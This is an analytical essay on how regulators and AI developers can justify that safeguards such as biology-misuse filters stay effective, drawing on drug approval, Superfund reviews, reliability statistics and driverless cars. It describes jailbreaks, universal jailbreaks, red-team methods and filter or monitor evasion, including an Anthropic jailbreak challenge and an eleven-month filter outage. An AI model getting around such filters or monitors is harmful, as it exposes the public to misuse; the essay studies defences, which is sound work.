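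The procedure caused much of the delay. Covis received extra time to submit its data, the FDA took another eight months to grant the hearing, and the parties then spent over a year disputing documents and choosing the committee. The FDA also had little practice at forcing a drug off the market. Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time it had formally done so with a drug approved on promising early data, because earlier manufacturers had given in once the agency made its intentions clear. Many doctors didn't wait for the outcome, and by the time of the hearing, use of the treatment had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication, according to Covis.

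### The powers added in 2022

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more control over these trials. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some companies had not settled on a trial plan or enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval. The FDA must also set the trial's conditions by the day of approval, and these may include enrollment targets and milestones, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Companies must report their progress every six months. The new procedure for withdrawing approval did not apply to cases already under way, such as Makena's.

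Previously the FDA could impose fines of no more than $1 million, according to White & Case's *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trials Requirement May Further Complicate Life Science Deals*. Congress also replaced the full hearing with a shorter procedure in which the company can appeal in writing and meet the commissioner. But an approval still doesn't end automatically when a trial fails or a deadline passes.

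Requiring confirmatory trials to start early will probably help. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs whose trial was already running at approval reached conversion or withdrawal in a median of 3.0 years, against 6.0 years for the others. Some of this gap may exist because companies with promising drugs start their trials sooner. Still, a trial that has enrolled patients before approval avoids part of the recruitment problem that slowed the Makena trial.

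### Superfund and the five-year review

A drug's provisional period ends once it passes its confirmatory trial, but a safeguard that can wear out needs checking for as long as people depend on it. The federal Superfund program, which cleans up toxic waste sites, is closer to this. Its safeguards are remedies, such as a clay cap over buried waste or a plant that treats groundwater. The EPA chooses the remedy, and the polluters usually pay for it if they can be found.

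The law requires the EPA to assess the long-term effectiveness of each option and to prefer permanent solutions where practicable. Under the EPA's rules, a remedy must first protect people and the environment and comply with other environmental laws, unless the EPA waives one of them. The EPA then compares the options that qualify by their "long-term effectiveness and permanence", short-term effects, cost, practicality, and how far treatment reduces the danger of the waste. Staff judge permanence by how dangerous the remaining waste will be and how reliable the controls are, including whether a cap or wall may need replacing. The EPA can modify its choice in response to the views of the state and local residents.

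Superfund therefore applies an absolute test before a comparative one, so a cheap cap can be chosen over excavation only if it is protective. Under REACH, by contrast, an applicant that fails the absolute test can try the comparative one.

If a remedy leaves too much waste for unrestricted use of the site, the EPA must review it at least every five years. Reviewers ask whether the remedy is working as intended, whether the original assumptions about exposure, toxicity and clean-up levels still hold, and whether any other new information casts doubt on it. These questions would also be worth asking about an AI filter.

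A bad or missed review doesn't end the remedy. Digging up a cap because its review was late would only make things worse. The EPA can instead order repairs or choose another remedy, and its settlements usually let it pursue the polluters again if new information shows the first remedy isn't protective. An AI model is different because switching it off removes the hazard along with the safeguard.

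In 1999 the EPA's inspector general reported that the backlog of overdue reviews had nearly tripled since an audit four years earlier. By 2006 the EPA had reduced the backlog and issued better guidance, but the inspector general found that some reviews still did not fully support their conclusions. The EPA is also in the awkward position of judging remedies it chose itself.

A site's surroundings also change between reviews. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that about 60% of the Superfund sites it examined were in areas that climate change may expose to more flooding, storm surge or wildfire. At the San Jacinto River in Texas, contractors finished a temporary cap over dioxin waste in 2011. After Hurricane Harvey damaged the cap in 2017, the EPA measured dioxin at more than 2,000 times its clean-up level in a sample from the site. A storm can ruin a cap in a day, so inspecting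 caps after every major storm may matter more than reviewing them every five years.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

For frontier AI, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed "dynamic safety cases" that people revise as conditions change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method links claims in the safety case to live measurements called safety performance indicators.

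Suppose the company claims that fewer than 1% of dangerous requests get past its biology filter. The indicator could be the share that gets through in weekly attack tests. If that share rises above 1%, the claim and any conclusions that depend on it lose their support, and staff must re-examine that part of the argument. Because a measurement triggers the review, staff don't have to wait for a scheduled report, such as one of Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports. But the revision is only partly automated, and the approval doesn't end automatically, so someone still has to decide whether the unsupported claim means the model should be taken off the market.

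The developer may not control every change that matters. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build products on another company's model, which can change without notice. A hospital that tested its assistant in March may be using a different model in April. Its safety case would need a trigger for supplier updates, and the supplier would have to announce them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends other triggers, including a jump in the model's abilities, a wider deployment and news of a new threat. The reviewers also ask developers to state the conditions under which a safety case no longer holds, which comes close to automatic expiry. Google DeepMind had said that its argument also covered the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers found this limit informal because it was not tied to anything measurable.

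Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In older industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and tests are only part of the evidence. On this view, the biology company should also explain what it did in training to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Keeping it out would help with durability, since knowledge the model never acquired is harder for an attacker to extract than knowledge behind a filter.

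*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites research showing that engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, at considerable cost and with frequent mistakes. Some checks can run automatically. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a driving system called SMIRK, whose safety case includes a monitor that detects inputs unlike those in its training data. However, a monitor of this kind could miss a dangerous request that an attacker has disguised as an ordinary one.

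### Change plans for AI medical devices

The 2022 law that strengthened accelerated approval also addressed medical devices that change after approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can now ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and may then make the changes described in the plan without another review.

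In its guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program finds strokes on brain scans. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the program on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The manufacturer would need a new review to have the program look for tumors as well.

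A company could use the same arrangement to update its biology filter every month against new attacks. It would agree on the tests in advance, so it could respond to a jailbreak within days and still have to prove that each update works. But the arrangement doesn't ensure that the filter stays effective, because only the company's own changes trigger the tests. If attackers improve and the company leaves its filter alone, it doesn't have to provide new proof, and the approval has no end date.

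Monitoring after deployment can fill some of this gap. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes ACR Assess-AI, a program that tracks how imaging software performs across many healthcare facilities. Hospitals can compare the software's answers with later diagnoses. An AI company can't check its biology filter this way, because someone who gets dangerous help has good reason not to report it. The company would have to keep attacking its own filter to learn whether it still works.

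### When a release can't be taken back

Critics object that a product in use is hard to recall. After the FDA proposed to withdraw the drug Makena, Covis fought the proposal for two and a half years. On the day of the withdrawal, the FDA acknowledged that supplies were already in circulation. A hosted AI model is in one way easier to recall than a drug, because the company can switch it off within hours. But by the time a recall is needed, hospitals and businesses will have built the model into their work, and officials may hesitate to disrupt them.

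If the company has released the weights, ending the approval stops only its own distribution and services. In the formula above, *d* becomes infinite for every copy already downloaded. A provisional approval to release weights is therefore a permanent approval based on early evidence. Withdrawing approval also comes too late when the first consequence of a mistake is a catastrophe. I think this objection succeeds against provisional approval of dangerous open-weight models, and supporters would do better to treat the release of weights as a separate decision that needs full proof beforehand.

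For hosted models, one reply is automatic expiry. The approval ends on a set date unless the company renews it with fresh evidence, so the regulator doesn't have to start a withdrawal. The European Union does this with its conditional approvals of drugs, which last one year at a time. The blood cancer drug Blenrep failed its confirmatory trial in November 2022, and its European approval ended in February 2024 when the Commission refused to renew it. That took 15 months, compared with 49 for Makena. (New trials later supported Blenrep in combination with other drugs, and it returned to the European market in 2025.)

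Those 15 months were possible because a European conditional approval stays valid while the authorities consider a renewal application, much as DCC Maastricht could keep selling its pigments. A stricter rule would end the approval on its expiry date, even if the regulator hadn't finished its review. A company could then lose its approval because the regulator was slow, and a regulator with a small staff might approve renewals it hadn't read. The FRONTIER Act also uses automatic expiry, but applies it to the government's suspension of a model rather than to an approval.

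The company might also stage access to its model, releasing it first to vetted biologists, then to universities and only later to the public, with new evidence before each step. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that companies make safety cases at several such milestones. A regulator can refuse the next stage more easily than it can take a product away from people who already use it. But vetted biologists probably won't attack the filter as the public would, so success with them is weak evidence for the next stage. Testing a hosted version before releasing the weights has a similar flaw. It may show what people try to do with the model, but a filter that worked on the company's servers gives no protection once somebody runs the model without it.

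A regulator could also borrow the 2022 rule and require the follow-up tests to be under way before approval. The company would have to hire outside attackers, pay them for the whole year and set up the monitoring before it released anything. Follow-up testing is easier for AI than for drugs, because red-teamers don't need a placebo group and can test the filter while everyone else uses the model. The company and the regulator would have to agree beforehand on what counts as failure, for instance a jailbreak that still works after two weeks. If they waited until a test had gone badly, the company could argue for its own interpretation of the results, as Covis did with the 87 women.

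## How much evidence each standard demands

Supporters of proof before release believe a company can show in advance that its biology filter will last, while supporters of provisional approval doubt it. Part of the answer comes from calculating how many tests or months without a failure it takes to support a claim about the filter.

### A fixed limit

Suppose the regulator will accept a filter that lets through no more than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. Testers send it *n* such requests, and it stops every one. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any failure rate that would have given them a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

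$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a safeguard that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 100. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

If one request gets through, the testers need about 47,000 tests in all to support the same claim, and if two get through, about 63,000. A filter also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. One that lets through 1 in 20,000 requests, half the permitted rate, would do so only 22% of the time, and one that lets through 1 in 100,000 would do so 74% of the time.

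A software company could gather all of this evidence. At ten requests a second, 30,000 tests take 50 minutes, although somebody still has to check that the answers were harmless.

### Attackers don't choose requests at random

The rule of three only works if the test requests resemble the ones the filter will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the same point about ordinary programs, arguing that engineers can't test a program on one selection of inputs and use the result to predict its reliability on another. Attackers choose the requests they send to a filter, so those requests may differ from the ones used in testing.

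Suppose only one odd phrasing gets past the filter, and it turns up in 1 of every million test requests. Testers who send 30,000 requests will miss it 97% of the time and report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Then somebody finds the phrasing and posts it online, and it works every time for everyone who uses it. The testers' figure was correct as an average over their own requests, but it doesn't apply to attackers who deliberately use the phrasing that works.

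The tests may also be less independent than they look. Suppose 30 red-teamers make 1,000 attempts each and all fail. Each failure suggests to that person what to try next, so it is more accurate to count 30 searches than 30,000 tests. By the rule of three, the chance that the next equally skilled red-teamer finds a way through could still be as high as about 10%. To bring that bound down to 1 in 10,000, the company would have to hire 30,000 red-teamers. Even 30 may be too high a count if the red-teamers all read the same forums and try the same tricks.

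A company that places two filters in a row cannot safely reduce testing by assuming that they fail independently. If they did, and each let through 1 request in 100, only 1 in 10,000 would get past both, and 300 clean tests of each filter would seem to be enough. Aviation engineers had a similar idea of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why nobody could rely on it. They cited an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another.

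Butler and Finelli also showed that a long test can mislead. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. Similarly, a dangerous request disguised as a question about vaccines might get past both of the company's filters. Testers can find out how often this happens only by attacking both filters together, which again takes 30,000 tests.

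### A comparison with a baseline

Under a comparative standard, the accepted excess *m* is called the non-inferiority margin. Testers attack the company's filter and the baseline, subtract the baseline's failure rate from the filter's, and calculate a confidence interval around the difference. The company passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. Equal scores in a small test aren't enough, because the interval will be wide enough to cross the margin.

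The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The starting assumption is that the new drug is worse than the old one by a set margin or more, and the manufacturer must produce enough data to reject that assumption. If the two drugs were assumed to be equal, a manufacturer could pass the test by running a trial too small to reveal any difference.

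When the two filters are in fact equally good, the number of tests for each is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

*p* is the failure rate they share and *m* is the margin. The value 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a filter that is worse by the full margin, and 0.842 gives an equally good filter an 80% chance of passing (80% power). Drug regulators usually tolerate only a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a product, which requires about 27% more tests.

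| Baseline's failure rate | Margin | Failure rate the margin allows | Tests of each filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 percentage points | 13% | about 90 |
| 10% | 5 percentage points | 15% | about 450 |
| 5% | 1 percentage point | 6% | about 5,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | half the baseline's rate | 1.5 in 10,000 | about 495,000 |

Medical researchers mostly use margins near the top of this table. Among the trials that compared proportions in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the typical margin was 8 percentage points and the smallest was half a point. For a treatment that fails 10% of the time and a margin of 5 points, *artbin*, a sample-size program by Babiker, Royston and colleagues, gives 457 patients per group, close to the formula's answer.

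For rare disasters, the relevant row is the last one, where the comparison requires about 990,000 tests in total and the fixed limit requires 30,000. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a more general version of the formula and warns against using it for rates close to 0% or 100%. The result should still be roughly right here, since testers would expect about 50 failures from each filter.

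Comparison takes so many tests in this case partly because testers have to measure two failure rates, each with its own uncertainty. In the third row, if testers already knew that the baseline fails exactly 5% of the time, they would need about 2,900 tests of the new filter, instead of 11,800 tests of the filter and baseline combined.

A company could reduce the testing required by asking for a wider margin. If the baseline failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the margin is one percentage point, about 300 tests of the new filter without a failure would be enough. But that margin would allow a filter that fails 101 times as often as the baseline.

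A comparison therefore requires little testing only when failures are common or the margin is wide. For a filter that almost never fails, a comparison requires far more testing than a fixed limit does.

### When the baseline has changed

People use a non-inferiority test because they already trust the baseline. This trust depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the baseline still performs as it did when researchers first tested it. The FDA points out that a manufacturer usually can't check this within the trial. If the old drug had no effect on the patients in the trial, a new drug that matched it would also have no effect, but the manufacturer would still have shown that the difference between the two drugs was small.

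Assuming that a baseline still works as well as it did when it was tested is especially risky for filters, because attackers learn to get past them. Suppose the regulator accepted a rival's filter as the baseline because it let through only 5% of dangerous requests in last year's tests, but attackers can now get 40% past it. If the company's new filter lets through 40.5%, it will pass a large enough test that allows it to be up to one percentage point worse than the baseline. The regulator may then believe that the new filter stops about 95% of dangerous requests, when it stops only 59.5%.

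The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, warns in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the baseline performs differently than expected. The number of tests may also be wrong. If both filters failed 20% of the time instead of 5%, the 5,900 tests of each would give an equally good filter only about a 39% chance of passing. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* proposes that researchers agree in advance how the margin will change with the baseline's actual failure rate.

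Weak testing causes a different problem. If testers use only old tricks that every filter blocks, both filters will look perfect and the company will pass. According to the European Medicines Agency, poor trials make a manufacturer more likely to wrongly pass a non-inferiority test, but they don't have this effect when the manufacturer must show that its drug is better. A company under a comparative standard can therefore benefit from careless red-teaming, so it would be better for the regulator to choose the attackers.

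Drug researchers can detect such problems by giving a third group of patients a placebo, but this is often unethical when an effective treatment exists. An AI company can avoid that difficulty by working inside its own laboratory, where it can send the same requests to the model with no filter to confirm that they would draw out dangerous answers. It can also include an old filter with known flaws. If the testers can't get past it, their attacks are too weak to distinguish a good filter from a bad one.

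### A year of evidence

All of these tests measure how well the filter works on one day. To show durability, the company has to estimate how often somebody finds a lasting way around the filter, which takes months of evidence.

Suppose nobody has broken the filter in its first three months of use. The rule of three applies to months as well as requests, so the highest monthly rate of breaks that the company can't rule out is 3/3, or about one a month. At that rate, a filter has a 5% chance of lasting three months and about a 6 in a million chance of lasting a year. The company therefore can't rule out that the filter is almost certain to fail within a year of its launch.

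Now suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that the chance of a break within a year is at most 10%. If breaks occur at a steady monthly rate λ, then

$$e^{-12\lambda} = 0.9, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda \approx 0.0088 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{3.0}{0.0088} \approx 341 \text{ months}$$

One filter would have to go more than 28 years without a break. Even showing that the monthly chance of a break is no more than 5% would take nearly five years without one. At 5% a month, the filter has only a 54% chance of surviving the year.

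The company could try to gather 341 months faster by pooling 114 similar filters that have each lasted three months. This fails if one new trick would break many of them at once, because the pool then provides evidence closer to that from one filter than from 114. It also fails if the monthly chance of a break changes over time. Suppose it is 1% for the first half year, while attackers are still learning, and 20% after that. About 97% of such filters would last three months, but only 25% would last the year. Pooling more filters in their first three months wouldn't reveal the later increase, because none of them has reached month seven. Butler and Finelli similarly observed that if the failure rate of aircraft software changes over time, engineers have to estimate it separately for every stage, which takes even more testing than a constant rate does.

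Littlewood and Strigini looked at the problem from the other direction and calculated the chance that a system will go on working, given how long it has worked already. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time *t₀* without failing will survive a further time *t* with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

An observer who accepts a best estimate would give an unbroken filter even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. After three months, the filter would have a 20% chance of surviving another twelve months. It would need nine unbroken years to have a 90% chance of surviving that long. Requiring 95% confidence would raise the nine years to 28, but even nine is much longer than anyone waits to release an AI model.

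An observer may reasonably start with a more favorable opinion if, for example, the company's earlier filters lasted. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three earlier filters that each lasted a year would give the fourth an 80% chance, and eight would give the ninth 90%. This is much stronger evidence than three quiet months, but it requires that the new filter resemble the old ones and face attackers no better than theirs. Littlewood and Strigini thought that even ordinary software projects were often not similar enough.

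Under a comparative standard, the company would need about 940 months of experience with filters of each kind to show that the new filter's monthly chance of a break is no more than 2.5 percentage points above a baseline of 5%. Under either standard, a company with one filter and a few months of experience can't establish by observation alone that the filter will last a year.

### Failures too rare to test for

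Aviation engineers reached a similar conclusion about extremely rare failures. Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for about 10 billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first and the rest take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system in which the average time to the next failure was about 289 units after engineers had found 40 faults in 6,380 units of running time. By the 130th fault, they had run the program almost twelve times as long, but the average was less than four times as high. In some other large systems,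 about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Hardly anybody would meet one of these faults in ordinary use, but attackers look for them.

Patching a jailbreak can also create a new fault, so a company that wants to keep its 95% confidence has to rerun its tests after each patch.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. Engineers can collect enough evidence if a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, they can test a million years' worth of inputs in 16 days. An AI filter partly fits this description, because testers can send it more dangerous requests in a day than it might meet in years. But faster testing can't show how the filter will handle tricks that people haven't invented yet.

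Later writers have disagreed about how discouraging this is. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had set none because the limit depends on the system and on how much someone is willing to spend. Cheap computing had made very long tests practical, but doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could recognize a wrong answer.

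They also thought that if engineers can't show that a system meets a very strict requirement, officials may set a looser one for the early part of the system's life. This would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and they preferred officials to present it as one rather than stretch the technical evidence to fit the stricter requirement.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best case for checking this arithmetic against experience, because a large fleet is now on the road. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

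| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, given a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Better than humans, if it is in fact 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million |

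The first row applies the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles in the last row. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before sale by test-driving alone.

In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called this kind of calculation silly. He asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones had changed the question, because someone has to approve a car before 100,000 of them can drive those miles. He accepted that the assumption of unchanging cars and roads is usually wrong,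 but said the calculation shows how little a developer could prove even in the best conditions. Developers, he added, were still claiming great safety on very little evidence.

By June 2026, Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, but they had about three, or 95% fewer. Crashes that caused any injury and crashes in which an airbag opened were each 82% below the human rate.

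This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average human driver on those streets. The differences are too large to be chance, and probably too large for errors in the human data to explain. Waymo adjusts the human figures for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, but it makes no such adjustment for crashes that set off airbags, and the result is the same. An analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles also compared the cars with people driving recent models, a harder baseline, and found 90% fewer injury claims.

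Independent researchers have found a smaller advantage on a broader measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's cars had more of these crashes than human drivers did. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a longer period and leave out crashes without injuries.

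Waymo succeeded with far fewer miles than the 161 million in the table because injury crashes are common and its cars turned out to be far better than humans, instead of 20% better. Deaths are still too rare. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them and doesn't report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's total distance, so even a record of no deaths would have fallen just short of proving the cars no worse. If the cars reduce deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they cause fewer than humans do.

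The comparison also covers only some kinds of driving. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has few miles so far, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human baseline also changes over time. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, mostly because cars had become safer, so a driverless car that just matched the drivers of 1994 would have been far behind by 2013.

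The largest gap concerns future software. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, because splitting the miles among them would leave too few for each. Suppose the next version has a flaw that makes serious crashes ten times as common. It would still have an average of only 0.1 such crashes in its first million miles, so people probably wouldn't notice the flaw from the crash count. The cars would also still pass a comparison with human drivers, because their rate of serious crashes would be about half the human rate.

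A filter is harder to judge from its record than a car, because people search for ways to defeat filters and share them online, which other drivers don't do to Waymo's cars. Before each software release, Waymo checks the new version against acceptance criteria for the hazards it has identified, and it explains in a safety case why meeting them makes the cars safe enough. It doesn't rely on its road record to approve the release, but it later uses crash data to check whether the approval process is working.

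## How a safety case argues that an AI safeguard will last, and how safeguards have fared

No developer can watch one filter for 28 years before releasing a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that the filter may fail. Its hypothetical developer argues that it would notice the failure and repair the filter, or restrict access to the model, before anyone had time to do large-scale harm.

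The example follows February 2025 guidance from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Under this guidance, a developer states who it wants to stop and what it wants to stop them from doing, describes its safeguards, tests them, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and argues that all of this is enough.

The developer in the example runs an AI assistant on its own servers. It wants to stop novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) from using the assistant to cause large-scale harm. It trains the assistant to refuse, filters questions and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and updates its filters every 24 hours.

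### From red-teaming to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask over a whole project. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer tracks how many have been answered as the hours pass. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give).

The developer wants these results to overstate how well a novice would do. It therefore hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them large bonuses for success, and gives them anything a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks bought on black markets. These testers are allowed to start with the easiest requests. They can't own shares in the company, because they would then profit if the model passed. The developer doesn't ban their accounts, because bans would keep interrupting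 the test. Instead, a separate team tries to get around the identity checks to measure the delay a ban would have caused, and the developer adds that delay to the testers' times.

The developer must then work out whether this much effort would put people off. It calculates the expected yearly harm as

$$H = a \cdot D \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *p(t)* is the chance that somebody who spends time *t* on the project succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates *H* with the assistant on the market and compares it with a baseline in which the assistant is not on the market. The difference must stay below a limit.

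The safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose a novice needs 300 answers and could get ten a day from the unprotected model, so the project would take 30 days. If the red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards would add 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. If half of such people would persist for 30 days but only a tenth would persist for 90, the safeguards stop four out of five of those who would have persisted long enough without them.

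Experts estimate *a* and *D*, and the estimated harm is proportional to both, so a tenfold disagreement about how many people would try produces a tenfold range in the estimate. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can choose cautious assumptions, but overly cautious ones lead to false alarms, which would burden the company for no benefit.

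### The claims about the future

After release, the red team keeps attacking the model for as long as it is available and searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. The developer uses the new results to update its estimate of harm. If the estimate is on course to reach the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month as an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

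The example uses a simulation to check whether responding to a jailbreak within a month is fast enough. In the simulation, novices start projects at random times, and then a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any request, completely defeats the safeguards. Harm rises gradually because people need time to finish their projects. With the example's settings, harm took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that needs one month to respond has about two months to notice the jailbreak.

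The safety case makes two claims about the future. Claim C2.2 is that the tests give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. The developer supports it with the red-team results, expert judgment and the simulation. Claim C3 is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place, or improve them, for as long as it offers the model. The evidence for C3 is the developer's own procedures and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. In their summary, Clymer and colleagues add to C3 that the safeguards will stay effective, but offer no further evidence for this.

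To protect people for a year, the developer must make a new forecast every month and act on each one. This is much easier to prove than the claim that one filter will keep working all year, but it makes the argument depend heavily on what the developer does later.

The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse. That seems doubtful, since someone who had given up might try again after hearing that the filter no longer works. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails for harms that take days instead of months, because the developer couldn't respond in time, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

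### Anthropic's filters in use

Anthropic's filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, learn from artificial examples based on written rules about what the model may discuss. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration model protected by this type of filter. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Within those eight days, four teams got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000.

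Anthropic put its filters into regular use in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, and expected them to fail occasionally. It forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly known on at most 10 to 20% of days, or up to 73 days a year.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. More than 100 outside hackers a month had been looking for one, for rewards of up to $45,000. The hackers and other outside testers had privately found some jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes had taken longer than it hoped.

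In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers reported that red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on a newer version of the filter without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this record is still compatible with one jailbreak for about every 570 hours of work, which 100 hackers could complete in less than six hours each. The newer filter flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. This helps the filter last, because a company has less reason to weaken a filter that rarely bothers its customers.

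Anthropic's monitoring became weaker than it had planned. Its May 2025 safeguards report described a slower, more powerful set of classifiers that would search past conversations for signs of jailbreaks. By February 2026 Anthropic had lowered the priority of this work because the results had not been useful enough to act on. It still paid firms to look for jailbreaks on black markets. They found no universal ones, but Anthropic admitted that the firms might have failed to get into the places where people trade them.

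### Eleven months without a filter

The longest known failure of these safeguards came from a setting meant for internal use, not from a jailbreak. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting kept both the filters and the logging off on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

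Afterward, Anthropic had one of its models search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic judged the risk from its models to be very low. It also concluded that it met its own recommendation that the industry make a strong case for its safeguards. In August it raised its risk estimate to low and wrote that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely.

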